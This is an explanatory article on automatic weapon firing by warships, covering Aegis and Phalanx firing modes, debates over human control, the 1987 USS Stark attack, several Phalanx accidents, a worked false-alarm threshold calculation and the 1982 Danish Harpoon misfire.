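# Automatic weapon launches by warships: human control, false alarms and responsibility

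## How a warship can fire without a human decision

Modern warships carry weapons that can find an incoming missile or aircraft, select it as a target and fire at it with little or no help from the crew. Computers link the ship's radars and other sensors to its guns and missile launchers, sort what the sensors pick up, work out which objects look dangerous and prepare a shot. Engineers call this arrangement a combat system, or a combat management system. *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system* (Ponsford, 2018), a study for Canada's defence research agency, describes it as an aid to thought that connects sensors to weapons so that a commander can act on the best available understanding of the situation.

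Navies automated this work because anti-ship missiles left people too little time to do it by hand. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles, which added to Western navies' existing worries. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, speaking in the Washington think tank CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* series, traced the American Aegis system to the same period. The US Navy needed to stop many cruise missiles attacking a group of ships almost at once, and failures in live firings during the 1960s had shown that its older weapons could not.

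The number of countries with such defences depends on which systems are counted, and the figures here are old. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found at least 30 countries that had or were developing systems able to pick targets and fire at them under human supervision, on land or at sea. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, collected estimates from 2017 that 89 states operated air defence systems of any kind, and that over 45 states had about 2,000 close-in weapon systems between them. These are last-resort gun or short-range missile mounts that can find and fire at incoming missiles by themselves; the American Phalanx gun is a widely exported example.

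There is no publicly documented case of a learned AI model aboard a ship launching a missile as a precaution without a human decision. There are documented cases of older systems running on fixed rules firing wrongly, missiles launching without an order to fire, and crews shooting down aircraft because they believed a false picture of the situation. The lack of a public case involving a learned model is weaker evidence than it may look, because navies keep much of the relevant data secret. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, notes that even the main Aegis radar's detection error rate is classified.

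### One engagement, step by step

Militaries call the series of actions from first detection to final shot a kill chain, or a detect-to-engage sequence. Sources divide it into different numbers of steps. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) starts with three (detect, control, engage) and expands them to nine. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists 28 functions. Seven steps are enough to follow a single missile.

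On a destroyer with Aegis, which the US Navy first deployed in 1983, the main sensor is a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and so needs no turning antenna. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), an official fact file, this radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets. **Detection** happens when software picks an echo out of the background. The crew do much of their part beforehand, by setting which sectors the radar should watch most closely in that part of the world. Errors can start at this stage because, as Montgomery explains, turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can make a radar show contacts that do not exist or miss ones that do.

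One echo gives little more than a position. The software joins successive echoes into a **track**, the combat system's record of a detected object's position, speed, height and assumed identity. Operators follow the tracks on consoles in the combat information centre, the room where a warship displays its sensor data and controls its weapons, and they can enter data by hand. Everyone in the room works from the track and rarely observes the object itself. Tracks can also come from other ships, which can introduce further errors. Young describes how faulty position reports, misaligned sensors and different matching software could give two targeting systems different pictures of the same stretch of sea.

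During **identification**, the system and crew try to establish what the track is. The software compares its speed, height and course with those of known threats, and checks for a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends an aircraft a signal and reads its coded reply. A correct military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's set may be broken or switched off, and a civilian aircraft carries no military codes. Bode and Watts also describe a check in which the system compares the track with zones based on the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft. The crew consult the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and against what its forces may use weapons, and judge whether the track is a threat.

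If several tracks look hostile, the software ranks them by urgency, using criteria that people set in advance. This **threat ranking** is the most automated of the steps that call for judgement, and the only stage in Bode and Watts's breakdown with no human operator. In the next step, **weapon assignment**, the computer works out where to aim so that the interceptor and the target meet, which is called a fire control solution, and pairs the track with a suitable weapon. An officer watching the console can see which track the system has ranked first and which weapon it proposes.

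The next step is **firing**, which is done by the crew or the system, depending on the mode the crew have chosen. The radar then keeps tracking the target, and the software compares its path before and after the expected hit. The crew use this **assessment** to decide whether to shoot again, unless the ship is in a mode in which the system can decide that too. In practice the steps overlap, and with several missiles in the air the ship runs the whole sequence many times at once.

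### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the US Navy's specification for crews' combat system manuals, requires them to describe what the ship can do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic mode for each of its main missions, including air defence.

In manual mode, operators run the engagement themselves and use the computer to track targets and make calculations. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement, but a human must give the order to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at any target that meets preset criteria unless a human stops it. This is the only one of the three modes in which a weapon can launch if the crew do nothing.

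Terms differ outside the US Navy. Bode and Watts recognise only two modes, and use "manual" for any setting in which an operator authorises the launch, including what the Navy calls semi-automatic. Under either scheme, the change to automatic is a large one. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the US Army's land-based Patriot missile system from the late 1970s, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2017 that Patriot in semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, while automatic mode was a significant jump.

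A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, as in semi-automatic mode, someone must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, as in automatic mode, someone watches and can stop the system but doesn't have to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz found only a few such weapons, including the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area searching for enemy radars.

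In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, for which a human chooses the target before activating the weapon, from autonomous weapons, which select the target after a human activates them. An automatic launch therefore also follows from a human decision, but the person made it earlier, about a class of targets, without knowing which object would turn up.

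### How Aegis fires on a match

The earlier decision takes the form of if-then rules, which Aegis crews call doctrine statements. According to Montgomery, the crew obtain the characteristics of likely threats before a deployment, write general and threat-specific statements, and load them into the part of the system that handles command and decision. They should update the statements when the ship moves to another region. The rules can test a track's range, bearing, height, course, speed, identity and IFF response, as well as whether it is inbound, how close it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* also describes people inserting doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

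A much simplified statement, with invented numbers, might run:

*If the track is in the air, and inbound, and faster than 250 metres per second, and lower than 50 metres, and closer than 20 kilometres, and not identified as a friend, then engage.*

A cruise missile skimming the waves at 290 metres per second meets all six conditions, while an airliner at 10,000 metres does not. A friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken IFF set also meets them all, because "not identified as a friend" includes "unknown". The software would then apply its rule correctly and fire at the wrong aircraft. This would be a false alarm, which means that the system classes a harmless object, or nothing at all, as a threat. A missile that flies high and dives at the last moment fails the height condition until it is very near. This could produce a miss, which means that the system does not class a real threat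 as one in time. The crew could delete the height condition to catch the diving missile, but many more aircraft would then meet the remaining conditions. Whoever sets the thresholds has to trade one error against the other before seeing the target.

When a track matches the preset criteria and nothing blocks the sequence, Aegis can go from radar return to interceptor launch without human intervention. Popular accounts often call this most automatic setting "Auto-Special", though Montgomery describes the function without using the name. Work says designers built the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot for large raids that would overwhelm human operators. Work adds that both systems can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

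According to Montgomery, the US Navy normally interrupts the sequence before the engagement to put a human in the loop rather than on it. The interruption is built partly into the doctrine statements and partly into the hardware, through the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key-operated switch that enables or disables the vertical launchers. While the launchers are disabled, a match between a track and a rule cannot by itself launch a missile.

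The chain of command determines who may turn the key or give the order. Combat systems operators told Montgomery that a human, specifically the commanding officer, should always make the decision to use lethal force. The captain can delegate some of this authority to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre. *Battle Orders*, a set of US Navy training slides, teaches officers preparing for command to write down how much latitude the tactical action officer has to release weapons, along with engagement criteria and pre-planned responses. A ship's readiness to fire therefore depends on the captain's written orders as well as its software.

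### Whether the human can still intervene

Montgomery's operators also said they kept the break because they did not trust the system to work unsupervised. They did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact once loaded, and they knew that radar is fallible. Montgomery takes these concerns seriously but thinks keeping the break is becoming dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea in which a destroyer, set to require an operator's permission, has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds, and the missiles hit. On this view, a human check is a poor safeguard if it leads to the loss of the ship, and better-understood automation would protect both the crew and bystanders.

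Bode and Watts start from much the same facts but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that air defence operators have gone from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them, a role they call "minimal but impossibly complex". When a system runs at machine speed, even a formal requirement for human approval can leave the operator only a few seconds to veto an attack. This falls short of meaningful human control, which requires that people understand a use of force, judge it and be able to stop it. Bode and Watts want international law to require such control.

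The two sides disagree about what to do, but neither has much faith in a person who has only moments to judge a track. Scharre and Horowitz, who are more comfortable with these systems, partly concede this. They write that supervisors may be unable to stop the first inappropriate shot but can stop later ones, and that because supervisors sit beside the machine, they can physically shut it down if the software fails. This is real protection when a close-in gun fires at a drone, but it comes too late for the people aboard an aircraft hit by the first missile.

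Official language can hide how little control a human has over firing. Bode and Watts quote the British government telling Parliament in 2014 that Phalanx may acquire its own targets but that a human must authorise weapons release. Either British crews keep the gun out of automatic mode, or the government counted switching that mode on as authorising every shot that follows.

### Fixed rules, learned models and the word "AI"

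A doctrine statement is a fixed rule that people wrote and can read. Most fielded systems that can fire by themselves work on this principle. A similar method uses a target library, in which a weapon compares what it senses with a stored list of approved targets and does not attack if it finds no match. With a learned model, engineers show a program a large number of examples, and the program adjusts its own internal numbers until it sorts them well, so nobody writes down the criteria it ends up with.

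The difference matters most after an accident. Investigators can compare a fixed rule with the recorded track and see which conditions the track met, although Montgomery's interviews suggest that many readable rules together can still behave in ways their users do not foresee. A learned model has no such list of conditions to check. In a 2023 CNAS commentary on new US policy, Paul Scharre dates the rise of deep learning, the dominant kind of learned model, to 2012 and notes that such systems often have problems with transparency and explainability.

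Both kinds are called AI because the common definitions are based on what a machine does, regardless of how it does it. The US Department of Defense defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or drawing conclusions. Aegis meets that definition, so Montgomery classes it as narrow AI, meaning AI with a limited set of goals. In 2019 the head of the US Missile Defense Agency, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, likewise said that AI could be found in weapons 15 or 20 years old. Johnson and colleagues borrow a scheme that divides the history of AI into waves, with rule-based expert systems from the 1970s to the 1990s and statistical learning from the 2000s on. A headline about an "AI" that fired a missile could refer to either kind.

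Navies will probably use learned models to interpret sensor data before they use them to decide when to fire. Johnson and colleagues used their own subjective judgement to score eight AI methods against their 28 functions, aiming to support human decisions and not necessarily to replace them. They report that research on using AI to combine data from many sensors is maturing. If navies adopt AI there first, a learned model could label a track hostile, and a conventional programmed rule or an officer could then launch a weapon based on that label.

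### Precautionary launches and three kinds of event

A precautionary launch is made before an attack is confirmed, because waiting is judged too dangerous. An officer can order one, or automatic mode can produce one if the crew have set the criteria so wide that a track qualifies on weak evidence. In the automatic case, the crew in effect judged waiting too dangerous when they set the criteria.

Despite the similar wording, a precautionary launch is different from the legal duty to take precautions in attack, and the two often conflict. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and must take feasible steps to spare civilians. For war at sea and in the air, the treaty requires "all reasonable precautions". A precautionary launch protects whoever fires, while the legal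 duty protects everyone else and is usually a reason to check the track again.

Wrong launches fall into three kinds, according to what triggered the weapon. Suppose a warship's weapon destroys a civilian helicopter. In a machine decision, the ship was in automatic mode and the system fired because the helicopter's track met the criteria, with no order for that shot. In a human decision on a false picture, an officer ordered the shot because the displays or colleagues' reports indicated that the helicopter was an attacker. In a fault, a broken part, a software error in the firing circuit, or a mistake during maintenance or a drill set off the weapon, and neither the targeting criteria nor an officer had selected the helicopter. A fault is the clearest example of an unintended launch, one that nobody with authority to fire meant to happen.

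Investigators also need different evidence to establish each cause of a launch: the mode setting and loaded rules for a machine decision, the recorded displays and voices for a human decision, and the launcher, its wiring and the maintenance log for a fault. Some defences also fail to fire during an attack, and investigators then need to know whether the system missed the threat or the crew had left it in a mode that could not fire.

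An event can have several of these causes, so its classification has to depend on whether a person or the system made the last decision to fire. If software confuses two tracks and an officer then orders the shot, a person made the decision, however much the software error misled them. If a crew leave automatic mode on by mistake and the system fires at a track that meets its criteria, the system made the decision, even though the crew made that possible.

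## The Phalanx gun: USS Stark in 1987 and four accidents from 1983 to 1996

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that shares its mount with two radars and a computer. It needs little from the ship beyond electricity, cooling water and a compass heading, so navies can bolt it to almost any vessel with clear deck space. The US Navy put the first production guns to sea in 1980. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, no Phalanx shot down a hostile missile until 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used one in the Red Sea.

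The Phalanx gun has failed both on standby and when ready to fire. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark had their Phalanx on standby when two missiles struck the ship, killing 37 sailors. In four accidents between 1983 and 1996, guns that were ready to fire killed two people, damaged three ships and shot down a friendly aircraft.

### How Phalanx searches, tracks and fires

The upper of the two radars turns 90 times a minute, searching for anything that approaches the ship. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, it first detects a missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). The software then tracks the object and discards it if it is moving away, if its heading and speed would not allow it to turn and hit the ship, or if its speed falls outside limits that the operator can adjust. Phalanx does not use IFF (identification friend or foe), so it cannot distinguish a friendly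 aircraft that passes these tests from an enemy one.

A narrower, more precise radar locks on at about 5 nautical miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2. This radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets. The computer measures how far the bullets are passing from the target and shifts the aim until the gap closes, a method called closed-loop spotting. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar, or when it changes speed and direction so abruptly that it must be breaking up. The gun then turns to the next threat. The early version fired 3,000 rounds a minute from a 990-round drum, enough for about 20 seconds.

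Naval Gazing gives much shorter distances, about 6,000 yards (5.5 km) for detection and 2,000 yards (1.8 km) for firing. It also gives a reaction time of about three seconds for a new target. Both sets of figures are unofficial and may describe different versions of the gun.

On standby, Phalanx has power but cannot fire. In the mode its crews call manual, which is actually semi-automatic, the gun tracks the target and recommends firing. Phalanx also has an automatic mode, in which the tests above are the preset criteria.

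### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1987, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The United States was officially neutral but regarded Iraq as almost an ally. The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*, published in *Proceedings* in May 1988, counts 330 Iraqi anti-shipping flights in the nine months before the attack on the USS Stark. These flights had hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship.

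Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack for the navy and reported in June 1987. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy of his report with nearly all of his opinions blacked out. It shows that Stark's officers had fair warning. Briefers told them in February that a deliberate attack on a US ship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Their rules of engagement allowed them to act against an imminent threat and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

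The timeline below combines Sharp's findings with distances from the U.S. Naval Institute. Times are local, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, knows of an Iraqi aircraft 200 miles away. A US radar plane is tracking it, and the destroyer USS Coontz is relaying the track. |
| 20:15 | Brindel visits the combat information centre and tells the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the aircraft closely. |
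| 20:50 | The sailor who operates the Phalanx leaves for the toilet without telling Moncrief, and is still away when the missiles arrive. |
| 20:55 | Brindel, now on the bridge, asks why Stark's own radar does not show the aircraft. An operator changes the range setting. |
| 20:58 | The radar picks up the aircraft at 70 miles. Brindel has just left for his cabin, and nobody tells him. |
| 21:02 | An operator tells Moncrief that the aircraft will pass within 4 miles. Its radar locks on to Stark for several seconds. |
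| 21:03 | With the aircraft at 43 miles, the operator asks to send a radio warning. Moncrief answers, "No, wait". |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards Stark at 32.5 miles. Nobody in the combat information centre notices. |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires an Exocet missile from 22.5 miles. A lookout sees a bright light and reports an object on the surface. Moncrief notices the turn, sends for Brindel and orders radio warnings. |
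| 21:08 | Stark sends two warnings. The pilot fires another Exocet. A sailor runs up on deck to arm the decoy launchers, which takes about 45 seconds. |
| 21:09 | The lookout's call of "missile inbound" reaches the bridge but not Moncrief. An Exocet hits and fails to explode, but spreads burning fuel. The other hits 20 to 30 seconds later and explodes. |

Nobody ordered any weapon to engage. The U.S. Naval Institute says Moncrief put the Phalanx on standby at about 21:08, while Sharp found that it was on standby throughout the attack and that nobody switched it even to manual. On either account the gun could not fire. Stark therefore belongs with the cases in which defences did not fire. People failed to recognise a real threat in time, and they had left the gun in a mode in which it could not make up for their mistake.

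Accounts differ on why the gun was on standby. Naval Gazing says the crew feared that the gun might attack something it shouldn't. That would fit the U.S. Naval Institute's account that commanders in the Gulf worried about mines and about political incidents such as shooting down an Iraqi aircraft. But the findings that the U.S. Navy released suggest that the gun was on standby because the operator was away, the weapons control console was unmanned, and Moncrief and the others on watch assumed that the aircraft would fly past. Moncrief believed the ship was at a lower state of readiness than Brindel did.

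Putting the gun in automatic mode might not have saved the ship. Its calibration was overdue, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. It had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a wrongly connected wire, although Brindel's combat systems officer had said it would work. The missiles also came from 30 degrees off the port bow, close to the edge of the gun's arc of fire, and Stark never turned to give it a clear shot. Three days earlier, in trials off Puerto Rico, a sister ship's sensors had at times lost track of simulated Exocets. Sharp was more confident. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the report's conclusion that the combat system had the inherent capability to defend the ship "if properly employed", but the attack did not test this because the gun was on standby.

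The crew also had options short of shooting. On 14 May an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer Coontz in much the same way. Coontz's crew asked the aircraft to identify itself when it was 39 miles away, turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. If Moncrief had done the same at 21:03, the pilot approaching Stark might have realised that his target was an American warship. Iraq later said that he had mistaken Stark for an Iranian tanker.

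Sharp recommended a court-martial for Brindel. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*, citing unnamed officials, said the charge was expected to be negligence. The navy decided against a trial, but reprimanded Brindel and relieved him of command. He retired at the lower rank of commander, and Moncrief resigned. Iraq apologised and later paid about $27 million for the deaths. The U.S. Naval Institute's article disagrees with Sharp about who was to blame. It clears the ship, the weapons and the crew, and blames a peacetime navy that discouraged the alertness needed that night.

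### Two deaths in drone exercises, 1983 and 1989

On 10 February 1983 the frigate USS Antrim was practising firing its Phalanx at a target drone off the US East Coast. The gun hit the drone at close range. Wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire with the drone's remaining fuel and killed a civilian instructor.

The crew meant to fire and the gun destroyed the right target, so this accident was none of the three kinds of wrong launch. The published accounts do not establish the gun's mode or name the person who enabled firing. The accident exposed a limit of any last-resort gun, which destroys missiles so close to the ship that their wreckage can still reach it. Naval Gazing reports that the original specification called for stopping a missile at least 230 yards (210 m) from the ship, a distance that a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in 0.7 seconds.

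On 13 October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso carried out a similar exercise off the same coast. Its Phalanx hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. The second burst struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

If this account is right, people enabled El Paso's gun for the exercise, and it then fired automatically on the falling wreck because its software still classed the wreck as a threat. That would be consistent with NavWeaps's description of when firing stops, since a damaged drone that the radar can still detect and that has not clearly broken up may not count as destroyed. But the use of automatic mode is inferred from the gun's behaviour. No published finding confirms the setting or identifies who was supervising, and an operator who kept the gun enabled too long could have produced the same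 result.

### USS Jarrett hits USS Missouri, 1991

Early on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery on the Kuwaiti coast fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of American and British ships. One fell into the sea soon after launch, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other. The battleship USS Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, 2 to 3 miles off, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit Missouri. Most left dents, but one pierced a thin bulkhead and passed through a guest berth.

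The main official source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a study of depleted uranium ammunition. It gives the mode as "automatic engagement" and the cause as a malfunction. An earlier version, *TAB H*, called the cause an "anomaly", and neither version explains what went wrong.

The evidence that Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode is thin. For its account, the U.S. Department of Defense study cites a press release from August 1991 and a January 1998 interview with Missouri's executive officer. He could describe the holes in his own ship, but he was not in Jarrett's combat information centre and could not have seen how its crew had set the gun. Later accounts add little. Fandom's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a wiki page based mainly on the navy's official history of the ship, also reports that the gun was in automatic mode, but its citation for this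 leads back to the same study.

Sources disagree about when the burst was fired and whether it hurt anyone. Naval Gazing follows the historian Paul Stilwell, who placed it a few hours after the Silkworm attack, during another missile warning, and recorded one man slightly hurt. The Defense Department places it during the Silkworm engagement and reports no casualties.

The burst from Jarrett was most likely a machine decision caused by a false alarm, since the gun aimed at a particular object and no account says that anyone aboard ordered it to fire. It is harder to say why the chaff passed the gun's tests, because a chaff cloud soon drifts at the speed of the wind and should fall below the minimum speed for a target. The radar may have misread the cloud, the crew may have set the minimum too low, or a component may have failed. If a broken part set off the gun, the event would count as a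 fault, as does an accident aboard USS Lake Erie in Pearl Harbor in 1994. Sailors there had not properly done the required inspections of their Phalanx and had missed two rounds left in its ammunition drive, which the gun fired during a routine test of the firing circuit.

### Yugiri shoots down an American aircraft, 1996

The best-documented case of a Phalanx hitting the wrong target resulted from a human decision. On 4 June 1996 a US Navy A-6 Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during a multinational exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, Yugiri's crew were supposed to identify the aircraft first, then find the target behind it and open fire with live ammunition. Instead, the gun locked on to the aircraft and hit it. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked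 them up within minutes. One needed surgery for cuts to the face.

Officials disagreed about how far the target was behind the aircraft. The Americans said about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long. At the A-6's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been roughly 25 seconds behind the aircraft by the American figure. By the Japanese figure it would have been little more than half a second behind, which would have left the crew almost no room for error.

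Early explanations blamed a mechanical failure in the gun. In October the Japanese Defense Agency blamed human error instead, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The agency concluded that Yugiri's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake. It said it would discipline both officers.

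NavWeaps adds that the gun was in manual control, which would mean that a human had to order the burst. The site is not a strong source for this, since it cites no document and misdates the Stark attack by two months. The Japanese finding, as reported, does not specify the mode. Still, an officer ordered the gun to fire in the mistaken belief that the aircraft was clear, so a human made the decision. The software contributed by following the wrong object.

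The same error could happen with older guns. The NavWeaps page gives a first-hand account of a 1967 exercise in which the gun-aiming radar of the destroyer USS Halsey Powell locked on to a target's tow cable and began to follow it towards the towing aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along, and the pilot called off the exercise.

### How much time a crew has

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it is approximately

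*d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)*

where *d* is in kilometres, *h₁* is the height of the radar antenna in metres and *h₂* is the height of the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, increased by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. For an antenna at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, the roots are 4 and 2, and the distance is about 25 km.

The table combines this with NavWeaps's distances for Phalanx. The lower speed is close to an Exocet's, and the higher is about three times as fast.

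| Stage | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the radar horizon | 24.7 km | 82 s | 27 s |
| Phalanx detects it | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |

These times are best cases because they assume that the ship's radar detects the missile the moment it appears and that the missile flies straight in. With Naval Gazing's shorter firing distance, the times in the last row fall to about 6 seconds and 2 seconds.

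Against the slower missile, a trained operator already at the console has 70 seconds from when the missile crosses the horizon to when the gun should fire, which is enough to approve a shot. Stark's crew spent most of a period that long finding people and starting equipment. Arming the decoy launchers alone took 45 seconds, longer than the faster missile takes to reach the ship from the horizon. Against that missile, an operator who waits for the tracking radar to lock on has about 6 seconds to judge the track before the gun should fire.

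Lieutenant Commander Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer, draws the same lesson from Stark in an article on the naval history site Station HYPO. Hilger writes that an Exocet takes almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, while a missile flying at three times the speed of sound takes 45 seconds. Hilger expects human crews to fall behind and wants the navy to invest in machine learning to help them.

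Some missiles leave more time. The Silkworm fired towards Missouri in 1991 flew at 605 knots, about 311 metres per second, but at a height of 375 feet (114 m). By the same formula, a radar at 16 metres could detect a missile at that height from about 60 km, more than three minutes before it arrived. The case for leaving a gun on automatic is therefore much stronger against low, fast missiles than against others.

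### When a shot is worth the risk

A crew setting the firing mode has to weigh two errors, and the arithmetic below shows what the choice depends on. The numbers are illustrative because navies do not publish how often their systems misidentify objects.

Let *p* be the probability that a track is an attack, *F* the cost of a false alarm that leads to a shot, and *M* the cost of a miss. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p × M*, and firing has an expected cost of *(1 − p) × F*. Firing is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which happens when

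*p > F / (F + M)*

If only deaths count, the threshold for firing can be worked out from two incidents. Suppose a false alarm would kill 290 people, as when USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and a missed attack would kill 37, as on Stark. An officer should then fire only if the probability that a track is hostile is above 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89%, so one who is 80% sure should hold fire.

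The threshold falls to 59% if a miss would kill everyone on a ship like Jarrett, a frigate of Stark's class with a crew of about 205. It rises if shooting often fails to stop the missile. Hilger cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, who found that missiles hit 68% of warships that put up no defence and 26% of those that defended themselves. By those figures, defending the ship prevents a hit in 42% of attacks. If a hit kills 37 people, shooting saves about 16 lives on average, and the threshold becomes 95%.

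How sure a crew can be that a warning is real depends on the share of tracks that are hostile. A hypothetical classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 tracks are hostile, it flags 99 of them along with 999 harmless tracks, so only 9% of its warnings are real. During a raid in which 1 in 5 of the 100,000 tracks is hostile, it flags 19,800 hostile tracks and 800 harmless ones, so 96% of its warnings are real.

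The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate, the share of hostile tracks among all tracks, differs. With the threshold at 89%, its warnings justify a shot in the raid but fall far short of justifying one on a quiet day. The break-even point is about 1 hostile track in 14. Automatic mode acts on every warning, so if it were left on outside a raid, most of its shots would be mistakes.

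A low base rate also affects how people respond to warnings. The sailor watching Stark's electronic warning receiver had switched off its audible missile alarm because, he later explained, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. This reaction is understandable if ten warnings in eleven are false, as in the quiet-day example, but it removes the protection of the audible alarm.

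The figure of 290 deaths is a reasonable estimate of the harm a mistaken long-range missile launch could do, but it is too high for Phalanx, which has an effective range of about 1.5 km and cannot reach an airliner at cruising height. Phalanx is more likely to kill people on nearby ships or the crews of low-flying aircraft. If a false alarm would kill two aviators, the threshold for firing drops to 2 / 39, or about 5%, and even the quiet-day warning exceeds it. This is one reason navies can be more willing to let a close-in gun fire automatically than a missile launcher. But if the gun fired on quiet-day warnings, the same classifier would cause it to shoot down about ten harmless aircraft for every attack it caught. Any navy that saw such results would soon order its crews to switch the guns off.

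The tests built into Phalanx partly solve this by ruling out many objects. Very few harmless things fly straight at a warship, a few metres above the water, at 300 metres per second, so far more than 1 in 1,000 of the tracks that do are hostile. Exercises remove that advantage because friendly pilots and drones deliberately behave like attackers. Three of the four accidents happened in exercises.

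A crew could keep the gun in semi-automatic mode, with an operator at the console, during quiet periods and switch it to automatic in a raid, but the first missile of a raid arrives while conditions still look quiet. On Stark, the base rate of attacks seemed close to zero until 21:07, and somebody would have had to change the setting in the next two minutes.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. If two unrelated sensors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless tracks, both will flag the same harmless track only once in 10,000 times. But sensors that share a faulty input can be wrong together every time, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. This problem matters in the case of USS Gettysburg in 2024. A faulty setting can also cause a series of false alarms in one evening, even if the average rate is only 1%.

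The formula also leaves out escalation. Suppose Moncrief had estimated the chance of an attack from the 330 earlier flights as 1 in 330. A warning from the imaginary classifier would have raised it to 23%. With one pilot in the aircraft and 37 sailors at risk, the threshold based on lives alone is below 3%, so under the rule he should have fired. About three times in four, he would have killed a pilot who meant the ship no harm. The United States was quietly supporting that pilot's country in a war, but the formula would have counted only the one death.

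## Missiles launched with no order to fire: Denmark 1982 and Taiwan 2016

Weighing false alarms against misses helps only if a person or a combat system decides whether to fire. An anti-ship missile launched from the Danish frigate Peder Skram in 1982, and another from a Taiwanese patrol ship in 2016, though nobody had ordered either launch and no system in automatic mode had matched a target to its criteria. Both launches were unintended and count as faults. The Danish missile fired during a technical test. The Taiwanese one fired because a petty officer practising a launch did not realise the console was live.

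Both ships had interlocks, devices that stop a machine from acting until a condition is met, such as a key being turned in a switch. The Danish ship's interlock failed although nobody touched it, while the Taiwanese crew disabled their ship's interlocks one by one.

### Peder Skram, 6 September 1982

Peder Skram was on its way from Aarhus to a NATO exercise in the Baltic. It carried four Harpoons, American anti-ship missiles with a range of about 120 km, in launchers just in front of the bridge. Commander Henning Olsen, the Danish navy's leading expert on the missile, had replaced several parts of the system and was running the last functional tests when one of the missiles launched at 11:28.

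According to Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas*, a detailed account on a Danish naval history site, the Harpoon passed several merchant ships, including a full car ferry, then crossed the coast of Zealand and cut several power lines. It exploded among trees at Lumsås, 34 km from the ship. The blast destroyed four empty holiday cottages and damaged about 130 others, but a retired couple 100 metres away were unhurt. NZPA's *Harpoon ‘hit’ in Zealand*, an early news agency report, adds that tents and camping trailers stood about 250 metres from the cottages. The missile had been heading for an arbitrary point in Køge Bay, almost 100 km from the ship, and hit the trees before it began to search for a target.

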